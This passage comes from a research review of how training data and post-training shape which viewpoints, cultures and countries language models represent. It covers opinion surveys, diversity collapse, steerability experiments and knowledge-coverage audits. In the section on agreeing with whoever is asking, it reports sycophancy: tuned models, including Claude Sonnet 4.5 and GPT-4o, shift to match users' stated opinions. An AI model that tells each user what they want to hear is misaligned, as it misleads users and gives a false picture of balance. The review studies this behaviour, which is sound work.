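It is less clear whether the raters caused the change. The groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models, such as educated liberals, resembled the InstructGPT raters, and people over 65 were among the worst represented. But Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI had not disclosed the data or raters behind its commercial models. AI21's feedback-tuned model also behaved much like models that had only been pretrained, so this kind of tuning doesn't always shift opinions towards the same groups. Even text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives on religion.

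Durmus and colleagues extended the method to other countries with 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They tested an Anthropic model trained with RLHF and Constitutional AI. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the survey, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. Most of the model's pretraining text was in English, so its leaning may not come from the raters. Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled, which is evidence against the feedback case, at least for this model.

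Ryan and colleagues could separate the stages better because developers had released intermediate versions of most of the models they studied. They used 245 questions that people in seven countries had answered. Every tuning procedure they tested moved models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany, Brazil or Australia.

They also tested Starling's reward model on 554 questions about countries from Reddit. It gave 99.4% of other countries a lower average score than the United States, but the language model trained on those scores did not show the same bias. A reward model's preferences may have little effect when the training prompts rarely touch on the subject. Auditing a reward model is therefore not enough to predict what the finished assistant will say.

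Dierking and colleagues offer stronger causal evidence, because they changed the training themselves. Using everyday dilemmas with one answer for each side of a cultural divide, such as individualism and collectivism, they trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side or the other. With supervised examples, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. The shift also appeared when the models answered in their own words. RLHF and DPO, each tested on one model, produced it too. Commercial post-training is far less one-sided, but the experiment shows that a developer can change a model's default viewpoint across many topics without changing its pretraining data.

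### When the answers become less varied

Opinion surveys cover only the questions pollsters ask. Other researchers sample many answers to the same open prompt and measure how much they differ. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this with 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion weights. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and used a program to measure how similar the answers were in meaning.

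Olmo's developers trained several lines of models from one pretrained model. The Think line learned from the written-out reasoning of two other models. The Instruct line started from the first Think version and learned from a wider range of examples. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the pretrained model's variety each step removed or restored.

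| Line | Supervised examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitating examples, before the models learned from any preferences. Parikh's one-word census found the same in another Olmo model. This is stronger evidence for the influence of post-training as a whole than for that of feedback in particular. But the effects of imitation and feedback are hard to separate. Some of the Instruct examples came from GPT-4, which had been through RLHF, so raters' preferences can pass into a new model through imitation. The DPO step also mattered more in the Instruct line, which had more variety left at that stage and whose training data included pairs judged by a GPT model.

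On story prompts, the tuned models in the Think line used a much wider range of words than the pretrained model, but their stories were more alike in meaning. On PRISM prompts, which often concern contested values, their answers lost 78% of their variety. Two answers may be similar in wording and still take opposite sides, and Karouzos and colleagues warn that their measures cannot identify which perspectives disappeared.

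Different companies' models also resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical. Within a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company, Alibaba, gave exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto.

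Jiang and colleagues' best-known example was the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". The answers appeared to form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a less tidy pattern. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river, 18% a sculptor and 14% a weaver, with many rarer comparisons. Of the twelve topics they tried, time drew some of the least varied answers.

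They also questioned the baseline. Answers to unrelated prompts have a similarity of about 0.1, but any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. Even when those answers expressed different ideas, their similarity exceeded 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Nobody has collected a matching set of human answers, which would show whether people vary more.

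Neither study shows which stage of training makes models alike, since both compared finished models. But Jiang and colleagues also tested reward models against human feedback, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. The reward models predicted human ratings less well when those people's preferences diverged, even if the answers were of similar quality overall. This makes reward models less reliable on questions where viewpoints matter.

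### Agreeing with whoever is asking

Human feedback can also lead a model to voice different views to different people. Raters often like answers that agree with them, so RLHF can teach a model to repeat the user's opinion, which researchers call sycophancy. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that this can make a model look more balanced than it is. If it praises the lace school to its admirers and condemns it to its critics, its answers as a whole will contain both views, but each user will read only one.

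In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to follow users' views on contested questions and scored poorly on whether they had good reasons for changing position. The surveys don't capture this because they measure only default behaviour. Once a user has revealed an opinion, it may influence the model's answer more than the majority view among raters does.

### Governments' demands

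Developers also have to satisfy governments. In China, interim measures that took effect in August 2023 required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The US order concerned government purchases, but a company that sells one model to both government and private customers has a reason to make the model's default behavior acceptable to the government.

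Neutrality is hard to define as a training target. Santurkar and colleagues point out that any reply to a question of opinion, including a refusal, expresses some position. A developer who wants a neutral model must still tell raters, or a judging model, which answers count as neutral.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, distinguish laws that require a model to omit something, such as Europe's "right to be forgotten", from laws that require it to assert something. A developer can comply with the first kind honestly by disclosing that the law affects the model's answers, unless the law also forbids disclosure. If a government requires a model to endorse a false claim, the developer must either obey or leave the market, and Kazeev and Phan note that companies have done both.

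### The defence of a narrow default

Narrowing a model's answers is largely the purpose of post-training. A pretrained model asked for the boiling point of water might continue with a joke or a wrong number, and few people would want to keep those answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost variety was errors by looking only at correct answers. Less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on tests of following precise instructions. Quality also improved on tasks with no single right answer. A language model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, even though the stories had become more formulaic.

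Kazeev and Phan go further and argue that developers should not try to reproduce people's pooled preferences. People hold systematic misconceptions. In rich countries, for instance, most people underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated, so a model that faithfully represented their views would misinform its users. People also tend to reward answers that flatter them. Kazeev and Phan think developers should aim for competence instead, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and the law.

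Their argument is weaker for viewpoints, because reasonable people can agree on every fact about the lace school and still judge it differently. Kazeev and Phan accept this and want models to allow for variety wherever legitimate values conflict. A narrow default can also make errors worse. Karouzos and colleagues tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and found that taking the most frequent of 16 answers lowered accuracy because the models gave the misconception most often.

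Dierking and colleagues give a more modest defence. A model has to answer even when it knows nothing about the user, and a predictable default is a useful starting point. An assistant may suggest a recipe with meat, as long as it switches to another when the user turns out to be vegan. The same could apply to the lace school, if a reader who asks for the critics' case gets a faithful version of it. But in their experiments, the longer they trained a model towards one side, the less reliably it could present the other side when asked.

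## Are viewpoints removed by tuning or only hidden?

Suppose that, after post-training, a model condemns the Orlenz lace school whenever someone mentions it, and a reader asks for the case in the school's favour. If tuning has changed only the default, the model will make that case as well as it ever could, and the training data still determine which viewpoints it can represent. If tuning has also damaged the model's ability to take up other views, asking will not help, and feedback also limits which viewpoints the model can represent. The default answer is the same in both cases, so surveys of default answers cannot show which has happened.

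### Training towards one side

Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a cultural divide, and their experiments can show whether tuning removes viewpoints or only hides them. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two actions from opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions: respect for hierarchy, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, achievement versus care, long-term planning, and indulgence. For example, one question offers a choice between planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open. Both answers are reasonable, so a model that can no longer give one of them has lost a legitimate viewpoint.

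For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model to favour one pole and a second to favour the other, making twelve copies. They used supervised examples for GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They trained the copies on 1,417 questions and kept the other 1,536 for testing, including every question about work or family.

The team measured the default by giving no viewpoint in the prompt and recording which action the model chose. They measured steerability by stating a principle, such as putting personal choice first, and telling the model to follow it whatever it would otherwise recommend. A question counted as steerable only if the model obeyed the instructions for both poles. They measured recognition by asking the model which of the two actions better fitted a stated principle, and it again had to be right for both poles.

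In another test, the models answered in their own words instead of choosing between two options. A judging model scored these answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The table gives average scores for the twelve copies of Llama 3.1 trained on supervised examples. Its last column shows the results of a later repair.

| Llama 3.1, test questions | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
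|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Written answers: support for the trained side by default | 4.0 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Written answers: support for the other side on request | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.6 |

Dierking and colleagues call the change in the first row "default collapse" and the change in the second row "steerability loss". Steerability fell to 27% after 48 of at least 1,300 training steps. By the end, the copies gave the trained answer almost regardless of their instructions. The results were nearly the same on work and family.

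The test format might explain some of the low steerability. Llama had learned to write out the chosen action, but the test required the letter A or B, and a few of the trained copies gave both letters almost no probability. However, six copies gave the letters at least 80% of the probability, and none of those six had a steerability above 0.9%.

Training made the models' written answers harder to steer, but later and much less than their multiple-choice answers. After 1,314 steps, the copies of Llama followed both instructions on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions. But when they were told to write in support of the side they had not been trained on, their answers still scored 4.9, slightly on that side. GPT-4.1 mini's written answers stayed easy to steer until the last two saved versions. People mostly ask chatbots for prose, so the multiple-choice figures probably exaggerate the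 change users would notice.

The DPO results show that a model's default can collapse without much loss of steerability. With a β of 0.5, which keeps the model fairly close to its starting point, the trained side became the default on nearly every question, but steerability stayed above 80%. With a β of 20, it fell below 25%. In RLHF, a larger β sped up the loss of steerability on multiple-choice questions, but in written answers the loss depended on the length of training, and the models with the smallest β ended up the hardest to steer.

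Dierking and colleagues also tested whether disagreement among raters preserves the default. They reversed 25% of the preference labels to simulate raters who took the other side. At the largest β, the copies still chose the majority's side on 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous labels. With a 55–45 split, the copies chose it on 70%.

### Unable or unwilling

A model that does not argue for the lace school may be refusing, or it may have lost the ability to identify which answer counts as a defence. Dierking and colleagues call these "won't" and "can't" failures, and the recognition test separates them. When a model does not give the answer that fits a principle when told to, the failure is "won't" if it can still pick out that answer and "can't" if it cannot. On most questions where steering failed, recognition had failed too, which points to "can't".

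They then trained the fully trained copies of Llama a little more, using only recognition questions, none of which included an instruction to adopt a view. Steerability still rose from almost nothing to 95%, while the default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. The default persisted in most of the twelve copies but dropped to 35% in one. Written answers also recovered, although about one in eight was too garbled to score.

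This repair suggests that the loss of steerability is separable from the default, and that the copies' weights still held most of what they needed, since so little training restored steerability. By contrast, models whose developers had filtered material about biological weapons out of the pretraining data needed a great deal of further training to catch up. On this evidence, tuning hides a viewpoint more than it removes it. But people who only write prompts may still be unable to reach the viewpoint, and most users cannot retrain the model.

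The evidence that models lose steerability because they lose recognition is weaker. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so Dierking and colleagues caution that practice on one may simply help with the other. Their figures also show that a model can follow a view, supposedly the harder task, without passing the recognition test. Before training, Llama followed both instructions on 88% of questions but recognised both sides on only 76%, so on at least 12% it followed both instructions without recognising both sides.

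A smaller experiment with real survey questions fits the explanation less well. Dierking and colleagues chose 719 political questions on which most very liberal Democrats disagree with most very conservative Republicans. The untrained model already took the liberal side on 82% of the test questions. Its steerability, the share of questions on which it followed instructions for both sides, was only 46%. Training towards one group lowered steerability to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%, so something other than failed recognition must have made these models harder to steer. Recognition training still raised steerability from the original 46% to 66%.

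### Released models

Dierking and colleagues say that their experiments do not describe deployed models, whose post-training usually combines many goals. They also ran each configuration only once. Other researchers have tested models as companies released them.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman et al., 2025) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. It measured steerability by showing a model a few examples, such as one person's answers to a survey, and having it predict the next one. The tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On tests of general ability, which also gave examples in the prompt, tuning lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons. The tuned models could therefore still learn from examples, but they adapted less well to a particular person.

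Much of the damage was overconfidence. In one test, the models saw up to 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey. The pretrained Gemma predicted the next answer correctly 42.1% of the time and the tuned one 40.4%. But the reported losses imply that the pretrained version gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 22% (geometric mean), and the tuned version less than 2%. The tuned model still ranked the answers about as well, but it gave very little probability to the ones it ranked low. This fits the idea that tuning hides viewpoints, although comparing only the first and last versions cannot show whether human feedback or imitation caused the change.

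Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, mapped the political range of 27 models. They had each model write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, first with no role and then in eight extreme roles, such as a left-wing authoritarian. Another model judged each essay's position. The test's map has two axes, left to right and authoritarian to libertarian, and they calculated how much of it each model's essays covered.

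A model's default position poorly predicted the range of positions it expressed. GPT-5 mini, with one of the most left-wing and libertarian defaults, covered 62% of the map, while DeepSeek-R1, with a default near the centre, covered 1%. From Llama 2 to Llama 4, the default of Meta's models moved further left and their coverage grew from 2% to 51%. Still, most of the models did not produce essays that were strongly authoritarian, or both economically right-wing and socially liberal. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi could not tell whether the models were unwilling or unable to write such essays, and they had no pretrained versions for comparison.

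### Three aims for a plural model

Whether any of this counts as a failure depends on what a model should do when people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) sets out three possible aims. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate them in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* with the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" In their example, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

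- *Overton pluralism* means covering the reasonable range of views. The model's answer would set out all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that people accept as legitimate in public debate.
- *Steerable pluralism* means adopting a view on request. If a user says that access for people with limited mobility comes first, the model should reason from that priority and follow it consistently.
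- *Distributional pluralism* means matching a population. If many users ask the question, about half the answers should favour the broad expansion, 30% the exemptions and 20% the current rules.

A model can meet one of these aims and miss the others. It may recite all three positions but argue poorly for each, or match the city's overall opinion while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two percentages still gets the overall 50% right.

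Covering the range of viewpoints or matching a population requires post-training to change the model's default answers. Steerability is compatible with any default, so the DPO and recognition results matter for a developer who wants to keep a predictable assistant.

### Training for more than one view

Dierking and colleagues propose *stance-distribution matching* to control how often each view appears by default. A developer chooses a target mix of views, and training adds a second penalty for moving away from it. In the ideal case, each view's share of the answers is proportional to

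(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−α) × (target share)^α, where α = β/(β + η)

The smaller the setting η, the closer the model stays to the target. In the earlier example, raters split 55–45, and ordinary RLHF with a β of 20 raised answer A from 50% to 98%. With an even target and an η of 1, A's share is 55%, and raising β further leaves it there. With an η of 10, it is 79%. A view included in the target can still become rare, but it no longer disappears just because the developer optimises harder.

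Two trial runs on a Llama 3 model each rewarded one pole of one dimension and set a target mix for another. In the first run, the rewarded side's share of the default rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence between the model's mix of views about hierarchy and its target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, the divergence fell proportionally less, from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many of the questions about individualism also involved indulgence, which the reward favoured.

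Unlike the formula, the practical version matches the target only across all the questions on a dimension together, because estimating the mix for each question would take too many samples. A model could therefore satisfy it by always praising the lace school and always condemning the glove factory in the next town. Dierking and colleagues have not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

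*Spectrum Tuning* gets closer to that goal by changing the training examples. Sorensen and colleagues assembled more than 90 tasks, most with many valid outputs, such as different people's answers to the same kinds of question. They tuned pretrained models on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest. In each training sequence, the model saw several answers from one source and learned to predict the next. On the test tasks, the tuned models were usually about as steerable as the pretrained versions. In the World Values Survey test, Gemma gave people's actual answers a probability of about 26%, slightly more than before any tuning.

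In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) aimed to make a model cover the range of views in a single answer. Their main reward rises with the share of viewpoints on a reference list that the answer matches, and a smaller reward discourages repetition. Without the second reward, the model padded its answers to match more of the list.

An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way scored 47.2 for coverage on the paper's own test. The original model scored 27.3 when prompted for several perspectives, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with such a prompt. On an outside test, the trained model scored 0.428, compared with 0.441 for GPT-5.4 and 0.337 for the original model with prompting alone. The training helped on both tests, but some of its advantage on the first probably came from learning what that kind of reference list contains.

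### Who decides which views are in bounds

All of these methods need someone to supply the views. Fu and colleagues started from perspectives that a ChatGPT model wrote and people then checked. If a situation had fewer than five distinct perspectives, a language model added more. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups. A model with a perfect score has covered the positions that another model generated, which may omit some that real people hold and include others that hardly anybody holds.

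Language models are also unreliable at counting the opinions in a passage. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) combined arguments from online debates into single passages and asked models to count the distinct opinions. The models tended to count too many. They also misread writers who conceded a point before rejecting it, a common way to argue about topics such as child labour.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two benchmarks that rely more on people. OvertonBench, the outside test that Fu and colleagues adapted, uses human judgments to measure how many viewpoints an answer covers. PluralEval groups opinions from natural crowd discussions and checks which of those groups an answer expresses. Its range of viewpoints therefore comes from people rather than a model, but the result depends on who joined the discussion.

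*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that no list can settle what counts as "reasonable", or for whom, and that the answer changes over time. Matching a population's mix of views avoids judging each view but requires choosing the population. The target mix for the lace school would depend on whether it came from the town's residents, labour historians or the former pupils. Wu and Bodhwani therefore argue that any claim to pluralism must name the people whose judgments define success. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only four tested Overton pluralism against an identified group of people, and all four used a general population. None tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or minority.

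Users of a steerable model have more choice over which viewpoints it expresses, but the developer still decides which requests the model should refuse, and users can ask only for views they already know about.

### The experiment that would settle it

To find out whether tuning removes viewpoints from deployed models, researchers would need a saved version from every stage of a real model's training. Karouzos and colleagues used such a set for Olmo 3, but only to measure how varied the answers were. Researchers still need to test whether each version can argue faithfully for a view that its answers do not usually favour.

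A fair test would try both plain instructions and examples of people expressing the view, because pretrained models follow instructions poorly. Every version should see the same examples, as in the work of Sorensen and colleagues. The models should answer in their own words, since multiple-choice tests can make steerability look much worse than it is. People who hold each view should judge the answers, because a model acting as judge may accept an outsider's caricature. If a version failed, researchers could give it a short course of recognition training and test it again.

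If the pretrained version cannot argue for a view even with good examples, the cause is probably the data or the rest of pretraining rather than tuning. If it can, and later versions can too, tuning has changed only the view the model gives by default. If a later version fails but a little retraining restores the view, tuning has hidden it from users. If even long retraining fails, tuning has removed it. Repeating the DPO stage with different raters' choices would show how much the result depends on the raters. Outsiders could run all of these tests on Olmo 3 now, but only the companies have the intermediate versions of the most widely used chatbots.

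## How large the representation gaps are and where they arise

A representation gap is a measured difference in how well or how often a model covers one subject, group, language or viewpoint compared with another. Outsiders cannot rerun a company's post-training, but they can measure gaps by asking its finished model similar questions about many places and comparing the scores. Most of the available measurements concern facts about countries, and gaps of 20 to 40 percentage points are common. A low score for the Democratic Republic of the Congo is hard to explain, because people may have written little about the country, developers may have discarded much of that writing, or researchers may have chosen unusually hard questions.

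### Questions about places

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, tested 34 models on questions that call for a list of three to ten items, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for an MTV choreography award. The 9,045 questions come from tables in Wikipedia. To score an answer, a program pairs each item in the model's list with the most similar item in the correct list, and another model judges whether the two match. The score, called F1, combines precision *P*, the share of the model's items that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the right items that the model found:

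F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the correct list has four items and the model gives five, three of them right, then *P* is 60%, *R* is 75% and F1 is 67%.

GPT-5.4 scored 36.5%, the highest of the models that answered without a reasoning phase. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasons before answering, scored 60.7%. Models from every company did best on the Americas and Europe and worst on Africa and Asia. These tests date from the first half of 2026, so the newest models probably score higher overall.

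Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran warn that North America accounts for 78% of the questions, so the overall score shows little about performance elsewhere. A model that scored 40% on North America and 20% elsewhere would get 35.6% overall. If its score elsewhere fell by half, to 10%, its overall score would drop by only 2.2 percentage points.

South America's high scores are surprising. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) cites an audit of text, speech and video datasets in which less than 0.2% of the data originated there. But people elsewhere may write a lot about the continent. The ListQA questions about South America may also mostly concern things that are famous abroad, because there are few of them and the annotators looked for popular topics.

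An earlier benchmark, *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025), covers countries more evenly. It tested nine models on events from 22 countries between 2015 and April 2025. The events came from Wikipedia pages that summarise a year in one country, and a language model wrote questions from the news articles those pages cite. For 12 of the countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo was among the countries with the lowest accuracy. Nine countries were still at least 20 points behind on events from before 2023, which predate every model's training cutoff.

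A country's GDP predicted accuracy on these older events fairly well (rank correlation 0.73), but its population hardly did (0.15). The figures for individual countries are less certain. For example, only 31 of the English questions about the Democratic Republic of the Congo concern events before 2023, so the margin of error is up to about 18 points. This margin is too wide to rank the country against its neighbours, but a gap of 40 points is too large to be due to chance.

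WorldBench, introduced in 2024, tests language models on World Bank statistics for each country. Models' error rates were notably higher for poorer countries, especially in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to a summary in *BRoverbs* (2025). In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), every model studied checked claims from richer regions such as North America more accurately than claims from the Global South.

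Accuracy depended less on the language of a question than on the country it asked about. Almeida and colleagues translated their questions into local languages for 16 countries, and average accuracy changed by less than three points in ten of them. It fell sharply in Amharic (Ethiopia) and Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea). Qwen2-72B's accuracy fell the most overall, mainly because it refused to answer more often when asked in languages other than English, and a refusal is poor evidence that the model has not retained the facts. Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better in the local languages than in English.

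These benchmarks share some of the skew they measure. ListQA and TiEBe both depend on Wikipedia, so neither can include an event or place that Wikipedia's editors have not covered. The United States and the United Kingdom supply 32% of the TiEBe questions, and Papua New Guinea supplies 0.5%. This imbalance makes comparisons between countries least precise where the gaps are likely to be largest, though it does not bias them. Relying on Wikipedia probably makes the gaps look smaller than they are, because it excludes the least-documented subjects from every country. WorldBench avoids that problem by using the same kinds of statistics for every country, but a model's recall of a country's economic figures may be a poor guide to its knowledge of the country's history or food.

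### Maps of a model's knowledge

A benchmark can reveal only the gaps that its designers thought to look for. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) therefore let a model's answers determine the next questions. They first asked GPT-4o mini for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, in the form "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT". A program then asked the model about each name in its answers, and repeated this ten levels deep. The result, GPTKB, has 101 million statements about 2.9 million people, places and things. It took 27 hours and cost $3,500 to build, including trial runs.

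A later version covers GPT-4.1. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, compared the nationalities it mentions with the world's population:

| Nationality | Share in GPTKB v1.5 | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 31.5% | 4.3% | 7.3 |
| British | 12.4% | 0.8% | 15.5 |
| Canadian | 3.3% | 0.5% | 6.6 |
| Indian | 3.6% | 18.2% | 0.2 |
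| Chinese | about 1% | 17.6% | 0.06 |

Relative to population, the model named on the order of a hundred times as many Americans as Chinese people. This comparison is rough because the map includes dead people, while the population figures count only the living. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it knew of more Chinese or Canadian entities, it answered Chinese, although the map has more than three times as many Canadian entities. A model's description of its own coverage therefore can't replace a count.

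The map also covers subjects unevenly. In a sample of 1,000 entries, 60% belonged to the humanities, 24% to the arts, 4% to technology and 0.2% to science. This is partly because the method follows names, and a biography contains more names than an explanation of photosynthesis.

Among entries in GPTKB v1.5 that state a gender, women outnumber men by 1.16 to 1. In Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain, the ratio is about 0.2 to 1. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to developers' efforts to remove gender bias, which would mean that developers can deliberately change which people a model brings up. But only about 22% of the entries for people state a gender, and the model may mention it more often for women. In the first GPTKB, "female" appeared nearly twice as often as "male", yet male first names were more common than female ones (47% against 37%). The evidence that women outnumber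 men is therefore weak, although the names are still far more balanced than in older databases.

Three language models covered very different subjects when asked to write encyclopaedia articles from memory. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million articles, and Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 roughly 120,000 each, following the links in each article to choose the next subjects. All three models started with Vannevar Bush, but only 7.3% of all the subjects in their first 120,000 articles appeared in all three collections. Saeed and Razniewski interpret this as a real difference in what the models know. It may also reflect the order in which each model brings subjects up, since the comparison stopped at 120,000 articles and a missing subject might have appeared later.

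English Wikipedia had an article on only 56.7% of a random sample of GPT-5 mini's subjects. For the subjects with an article, Saeed and Razniewski had another model check GPT-5 mini's claims against Wikipedia. The checking model judged that Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted 1.2%, and it could not verify the rest. The supported share fell from 94% for subjects one link from the start to 56% for those six links away, while the contradicted share never exceeded 2%.

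An invented claim about an obscure subject will usually count as unverifiable rather than false. If a model invents a childhood for a little-known engineer, for example, no encyclopaedia entry will show that it is false. Saeed and Razniewski therefore give the model too much credit when they conclude that the problem is a lack of evidence rather than a growing number of false claims. Hu and colleagues saw some invention of this kind in the first GPTKB, where the model generated numbered characters such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72". A model's output may thus include many obscure subjects that its weights represent poorly.

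LLMpedia also tested viewpoints by having models write about Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia from a left-leaning or a conservative perspective. The left-leaning articles used words such as "plunder" and "dispossession" more often, by 5.6 per 1,000 words, and the conservative ones put more emphasis on development. The accuracy of the claims hardly changed. The models could produce both viewpoints on request, even though their articles on this topic were the least verifiable of those on the three historical topics.

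The newest map, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), has 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million entities. As it grows, it separates entities that share a name, which should make later counts of this kind more reliable.

### What people wrote and what developers kept

Two obvious explanations for gaps of this size are that models reflect what people have written and put online and that developers chose which of that text to use. Both can be true of the same gap, because the effects multiply.

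Suppose subject A makes up 1% of a crawl and subject B 0.1%, and a quality filter keeps 20% of the text about A and 5% of the text about B. That leaves 0.2% and 0.005% of the original crawl, a ratio of 40 to 1. Suppose also that the text about B is in a language that needs twice as many tokens per word.

| Stage | Subject A | Subject B | Result | Who would blame this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
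| Share of the crawl | 1% | 0.1% | 10 to 1 in tokens | Those who say models reflect what people wrote |
| Share the filter keeps | 20% | 5% | 40 to 1 in tokens | Critics of curation |
| Tokens per word | 1.25 | 2.5 | 80 to 1 in words | Critics of tokenisers |
| Frequency needed to learn a typical fact | Above it | Below it | A learned, B not | Those who stress frequency and the optimiser |

Even if the model learned both subjects, post-training on human feedback might still lead it to mention only A when a question left the choice open.

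The crawl contributes a factor of 10 to the 40 to 1 token ratio, and the filter contributes a factor of 4. Because these factors multiply, their shares can be compared on a logarithmic scale, where the crawl accounts for 62% of the gap and the filter for 38%. A developer could say that most of the gap existed before the filter ran. A critic could answer that a filter with no preference would have left B with four times as much text. Both would accept these figures, but they disagree about what developers owe to a subject that had less text in the crawl.

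The developer could also undo the filter's effect by using each remaining page about B four times. Full equality would require using each page forty times, and Wei and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model learns less from copies than from varied accounts.

The first factor depends on more than what people wrote. Much writing exists only on paper, crawlers miss some of what is online, and developers decide how to turn web pages into plain text. Portuguese makes up only about 2% of the pages in a typical Common Crawl release, although it is among the most widely spoken languages. When Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini extracted all the text from the Portuguese pages of a release, they got about 100 billion tokens. When they used a tool that tries to keep only the main text of each page, they got 45 billion. One common set of filtering rules then removed about 20% of the documents, and another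 removed about 43%. Much of the lost text was probably menus and other clutter, but choices that developers rarely discuss in public can change the amount of Portuguese text more than twofold.

The link between a country's wealth and models' accuracy about it probably arises mostly before quality filtering, from how much people write about the country and put online. GDP predicted accuracy well in TiEBe, but Lucy and colleagues found that a country's wealth did not predict how quality filters scored its English web pages. Kandpal and colleagues' finding that facts have similar frequency rankings in differently curated collections also supports this explanation. These results don't rule out that filters reduce the coverage of small subjects such as the lace school at Orlenz.

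### Tracing answers to the training text

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, traced a model's answers about 110 cultures back to its training documents. They used OLMo-7B because the model's training text is public and searchable. They collected 300 completions per culture about food, using openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", then did the same for clothing.

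For each dish or garment, the study looked for documents that mentioned it near the name of a culture and were mainly about that culture. It then calculated what share of all the documents mentioning the item linked it to each culture. If one culture's share was far above the others', as Japan's was for miso soup, the study classed the item as memorised for that culture.

Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorised items, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The model had memorised at least one dish for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one garment for only 45. Most of its answers were not specific to any culture. Items that it gave for at least half of the cultures, such as chicken, rice or jeans, appeared in 79% of the food answers and 91% of the clothing answers. On average, only 4% of the food answers for a culture contained a dish memorised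 for that culture, ranging from zero for Trinidad to 42% for Mexico.

The model also attributed one culture's items to another, such as kimonos to South Koreans. These misattributed items tended to come from the cultures with the most documents. A model can therefore substitute a common culture's items for those of a rarer one, and a reader who does not know the rarer culture may not notice.

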